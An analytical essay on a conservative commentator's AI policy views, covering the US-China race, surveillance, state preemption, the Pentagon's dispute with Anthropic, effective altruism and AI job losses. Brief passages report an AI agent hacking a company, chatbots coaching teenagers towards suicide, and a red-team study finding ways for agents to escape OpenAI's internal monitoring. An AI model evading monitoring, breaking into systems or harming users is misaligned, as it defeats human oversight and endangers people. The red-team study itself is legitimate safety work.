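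He also wants the United States to build more data centres. Chip controls can slow China down, but American companies still need buildings and electricity to use the chips they have. In Small Wars Journal, Prodan writes that China has the infrastructure but lacks the chips, while the United States has the opposite problem.

### "Without becoming China"

Hall uses the second half of his slogan to reject a surveillance state at home. His examples are face recognition, cameras, and the data people have given away themselves. AI makes all three more powerful because software can search recordings that no police force has enough staff to watch.

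China's 2017 plan illustrates what Hall wants to avoid. In it, the State Council calls for AI that can analyse video, identify people by their bodies and faces, and supply "intelligent security and police products". The council hopes to detect shifts in public psychology early enough to keep society stable, and proposes a new social credit system. It also promises in the same plan to protect privacy and punish the abuse of data, so a general commitment to privacy evidently does very little to restrain state surveillance.

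Hall does not appear to have named a specific legal limit in his interviews, such as when police should need a warrant to search camera records or how long a company may keep them. The omission matters most for data that people voluntarily give to companies, which American courts have traditionally held the Constitution does not protect. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for long-term records of a phone's location, but agencies can still buy much other data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop such purchases, but it died in the Senate. Hall could support a similar bill without giving up anything in the race with China.

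Some Republicans have gone further than he has. Senator Josh Hawley (2026), in *Hawley Op-Ed*, explained why he was investigating whether Flock, a company whose cameras read licence plates, is breaking existing law. He wrote that AI-powered cameras take 20 billion snapshots of cars in America every month, nearly all of drivers who have done nothing wrong. De Dora and Villegas Bravo (2026), in *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance*, count more than 130 cities that have ended their contracts with the company.

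The right is divided over surveillance, though. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, titled one piece *America Is Building a Surveillance State Like China's* (2026), which is the comparison Hall fears. But Laperruque's *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* (2026) lists several writers on the right who defend Flock's cameras and play down the privacy concerns. "Without becoming China" could appeal to both camps because Hall has not said which American practices it would rule out.

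### Objections to racing

The main objection to racing is that it makes developers careless. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. Suppose the United States is 0.2 ahead in capability and China takes no precautions. To be sure of winning, the United States must keep its safety level below 0.2, which leaves at least an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, it could reduce the chance of disaster to about 40%.

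The model partly supports Hall, because a team with a bigger lead can be more cautious, and chip controls can widen the American lead without reducing American safety. But it also counts against his rhetoric. Hall describes a Chinese victory as a catastrophe, and in the model, the more each team fears the other's victory, the more safety it gives up. The model does assume that the winner takes everything. If the loser could catch up in a few months, both sides would have less reason to give up safety.

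Prodan argues for cooperation instead. He thinks the two countries are rushing to build something that neither understands or is likely to control, and that both would suffer if it escaped control or reached rogue states. He says each side now lacks something the other has, and he sees this balance as a chance to agree on rules. Yet he concedes that a country that paused alone would leave itself exposed, which is the core of Hall's case. He suggests that an AI could keep the other systems in check, but that would not settle how either government would catch the other cheating.

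In his interviews, Hall has not directly answered the argument for cooperation. He told Chicago's Morning Answer that safety and security are essential but that AI companies can't be left to define them alone. This addresses who should set the rules but not whether a race leaves time to follow them.

Hall's own fears suggest some room for agreement with China. He worries about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, a threat China has as much reason to fear as the United States does. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also reached a narrow agreement, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is close to Hall's demand for a human "in command", and it did not require either country to slow its AI development.

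## Regulation, jobs and the Anthropic dispute: Hall among conservatives

Conservatives broadly agree with Hall that America should beat China in AI, but they disagree about how much freedom American AI companies should have. Much of the argument is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Republicans who want AI to develop quickly mostly favour preempting state AI laws, because one set of light federal rules would be easier for companies to follow than fifty sets of state rules. Republicans who distrust the industry mostly want the states to keep their powers, at least until Congress passes federal protections.

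### The split on the right

The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks are prominent in the first group. Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that if AI is slowed down, people will die whom it could have saved. Sacks, who became President Trump's AI and crypto czar, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported. He meant a network of billionaires in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning and has funded much work on AI risk. Vice President Vance had a more partisan reason for preemption. According to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, he argued that it would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future.

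The sceptics include Bannon, Senators Hawley and Blackburn, and the group Humans First. Hawley and a Democratic colleague proposed a bill in 2025 that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to federal testing before release. Bannon signed a public statement that year calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. Glenn Beck, another endorser of *Code Red*, also signed the statement.

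The two groups fought over preemption in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. Blackburn supported the moratorium at first, then helped defeat it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* records her warning that it could weaken protections for children, creators and conservatives. She wanted Congress to pass federal safeguards, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a national privacy law, before it blocked state regulation.

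The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but argues that the pressure to centralise authority continued. That December, for example, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption still need Congress or the courts.

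They have not won the argument. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel that included Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah whose AI bill the White House had opposed earlier in the year. Florida's Republican attorney general has gone much further. He wants to stop OpenAI from developing its AI products until a court finds them safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026).

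Many state officials want federal AI rules as well as state ones. *A.G. Jackson Urges Congress To Establish Federal AI Regulations* (Eastwood, 2026) describes a letter in which 26 attorneys general of both parties asked Congress for oversight of safety testing and for mandatory safety infrastructure, but wanted it to leave existing state laws in force. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that lawmakers are more willing to regulate than before, but unlikely to do it quickly.

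### Where Hall stands

Hall wants conservatives to agree on a single position. He rejects both the "doomer" view of AI and uncritical enthusiasm for it. He agreed with a TBN host who suggested that trying to hold back AI's development was probably a "doomed venture" and that conservatives should influence it instead. That puts him close to Sacks on the speed of AI development, though he is closer to Bannon on the companies' motives. In TBN's *Digital Bias* (2026), he said that AI gives very few people a lot of power, and that many of the people building it want technology to "transcend humans".

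Hall does not appear to have said publicly whether Congress should override state AI laws or whether developers should face binding safety rules. Asked on TBN what the administration should do to control AI, he named only the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which large technology companies promised the White House that households would not pay to power the companies' data centres. Hall said the companies would modernise "rickety" grids, which could lower local bills. But the pledge is voluntary, and state regulators set most household electricity rates, so its success depends heavily on the states.

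Hall's other views could support either side on preemption. He fears left-wing control of AI, which is Vance's reason for taking power away from progressive states. But he also expects federal AI policy to swing sharply when the White House changes hands. If Congress preempts state laws now, a later Democratic government could write the national rules, and Texas and Florida would no longer be able to write their own. A conservative who shares this expectation has good reason to prefer Blackburn's approach, which would put the protections into law first.

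### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hall has taken a clear side in the dispute over military use of AI. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and it later demanded the right to use the company's chatbot, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, believed the government, not individual technology companies, should have the final say.

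Hall agrees with Michael. He told Chicago's Morning Answer that Anthropic's terms would give a private vendor an effective veto over command decisions on the battlefield. In his view, because the president is elected, no company's terms of service may override the president's authority, either when the contract is signed or when the forces are using the product. He called the confrontation precedent-setting. If one supplier can write its ethics into a contract, others can too, and a commander might have to check several companies' policies before using his equipment.

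Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon's final offer in February 2026. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request", he wrote in a statement that Common Dreams quoted. He also accepted in the statement that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. His objection to autonomous weapons was partly practical. According to The Daily Wire, he told CBS that the "technology is not ready" and that an unreliable product could "get our own people killed".

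Some people with military experience sympathised with him. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's best-known AI project, said of Anthropic, "they're not trying to play cute here" (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*).

Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop other military suppliers from working with it.

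Hall's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic. A company that refuses to sell a product for one purpose has no veto over a commander who can get a similar product elsewhere, and The Daily Wire reported that xAI and Google had accepted the "all lawful" terms. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work. Hall's worry is more serious in the short term, because forces that already depend on a system can't replace it in the middle of an operation.

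The phrase "all lawful purposes" also permits more than it may seem to. No federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it. Surveillance law has a similar gap for personal data that agencies buy from brokers. Anthropic's two limits would have covered both gaps.

Hall also seems to want these limits. He insists on a human "in command" of AI weapons and rejects a surveillance state. In *Digital Bias* he said that his book discusses who should bear the moral weight of taking life when weapons can kill with no human able to intervene. He disagrees with Anthropic about who should set the limits. Congress could settle the dispute by writing the limits into law, which would bind the president without giving any vendor a say. Hall told Chicago's Morning Answer that concerns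 about autonomous weapons and surveillance are legitimate, but he does not seem to have proposed such a law.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. It won the first case on 27 August 2026, when Judge Rita Lin in California ordered the Pentagon to remove one designation. According to CNN's account, quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), Lin accepted that the military should have wide latitude in choosing suppliers. But she found that it had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and had denied the company the process that the Fifth Amendment requires.

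Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges split 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). That argument is close to Hall's point about vendors interfering after the sale.

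Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that 17 former officials of both parties had supported the company, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". Their concern is understandable because most software companies can change their products after delivery. If that ability is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the Pentagon could use the same argument against almost any of them that displeases it.

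### Effective altruism and a "UN for AI"

When Hegseth announced the designation, he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism (EA). In September 2026, while the administration was attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom", Hall claimed that EA seeks a "UN for AI". In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

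Anthropic has real links to effective altruism. Barrabi (2026), in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists*, notes that Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud, was one of the company's biggest early investors. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's most important charitable organisations, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. She played down the connection in 2025, telling Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the term, but this is unconvincing given her company's history.

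Effective altruism's stated aims go beyond AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism describes it as an effort to find the best ways to help others and put them into practice, and the movement's donors have spent heavily on malaria prevention and other global health work. Some effective altruists favour international control of AI, but the idea has much wider support than Hall's claim suggests. OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspection agency for superintelligence in 2023, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, and the 26 attorneys general asked for international cooperation on the pace of AI development.

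Amodei's best-known recent proposal is also quite different from a "UN for AI". As Barrabi describes it, he wants leading AI companies to give "employee-like access" to outside evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Barrabi objects that METR has its own roots in EA, which is a fair reason to want other evaluators as well. METR has nevertheless produced findings that embarrassed a leading company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents and found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. An inspection of Anthropic would be a harder test of METR's independence, because the two have closer ties.

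Other critics accuse EA of being too friendly to the industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is too entangled with AI companies to stop them and too willing to let machines take over the future. Hall could agree with the second charge, since he fears technologists who want machines to surpass people. But the first is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description of EA as financing a campaign against the companies. Effective altruists have worked both with AI companies and against them, and Hall's claim treats them as if they had a single plan.

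### Jobs and basic income

Hall suspects a political plan behind predictions of mass unemployment too. In *Digital Bias* he said well-funded people in Silicon Valley have talked for years about using AI to bring about a "post labor" society through universal basic income (UBI), regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. He called this socialism and "mailbox money". He thinks the plan can work without mass job loss, because the fear of it is enough to build support for UBI.

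Hall's main example is Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who began planning a basic income experiment in 2016. Altman wrote then that he expected some version of the policy at national scale as technology eliminated traditional jobs. ChatGPT was released almost seven years later, so Hall is right that the remedy was proposed well before there was any evidence of the problem.

In the experiment, researchers paid 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that those who got the larger sum worked between one and two hours a week less. This slightly supports Hall's fear of dependence, though most recipients kept working. The experiment can't show what a permanent payment would do in an economy with few jobs.

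UBI is also not simply a socialist idea. The free-market economist Milton Friedman proposed a similar scheme, a negative income tax, and Republican-leaning Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982.

The evidence so far is against Hall's claim about fear. In survey experiments on Americans for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang found that telling people about the threat of automation did not change their policy preferences. That was before chatbots could do office work, so people may react differently now.

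Hall spreads some of the fear himself. He told TBN that Dario Amodei expects half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear within one to five years, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, expects it within 12 to 18 months. He compared the danger to a tsunami already visible from the beach. His versions of both forecasts were stronger than the originals. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI *could* eliminate those jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Suleyman's forecast, from early 2026, was about automating most white-collar tasks, which would not necessarily eliminate the jobs.

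The labour market in 2026 does not look like either forecast. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month.

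But layoffs are a poor measure of entry-level work because they don't include graduates who are never hired, and hiring had stalled by November. Goldman also saw AI weighing on marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology, while data centre projects had raised construction employment above its trend. This fits Hall's warning that office jobs are the ones at risk. Senator Hawley and a Democrat, Mark Warner, have proposed requiring companies to report the layoffs that AI causes, which would help show whether the losses are growing.

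Hall can warn that office jobs are at risk and oppose UBI without contradicting himself, but he then needs another answer for people who lose their work. In *Digital Bias* he said that many people, especially men, draw their identity from working and providing for a family, and may fall into "social pathologies" when they can't. UBI would not fix that. He looks to churches to provide fellowship and purpose, and expects an opportunity for religious revival. Few churches, however, could replace the income people lose.

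### Hall's advice to conservatives

Hall wants conservatives to use AI as well as worry about it, and his advice includes using it to find government waste. Software can compare millions of payments and flag duplicates or cheques made out to dead people. But deciding whether a programme is worth its cost takes political judgement. If Hall is right that chatbots lean left, he should hesitate to let one make that decision.

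In 2025 ProPublica reported that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had used an AI tool to pick out Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool misread the value of many contracts, in some cases treating ones worth thousands of dollars as worth $34 million. Officials using such a tool would need to check each result against the original records before cancelling anything.

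Hall also wants parents to guard their children against companion chatbots. He said in *Digital Bias* that *Code Red* documents cases in which chatbots coached teenagers towards suicide and young people died as a result. Courts are still deciding how far the companies are responsible. State attorneys general have brought some of the lawsuits over such harms, so a broad preemption law could weaken one of the few protections parents now have.

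In July 2026 Hall also commented on an AI that had hacked a company. His remedies for political bias would do little about that kind of incident. A buyer can't learn from a list of training data whether an AI agent will break into somebody's computers, and a ban on government contracts for biased vendors wouldn't exclude a dangerous agent that is politically neutral.

Hall's view that AI companies can't be left to define safety alone is more useful here, and people outside his movement share it. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. As one alternative, the 26 attorneys general asked Congress in their letter for transparent investigations of AI incidents.
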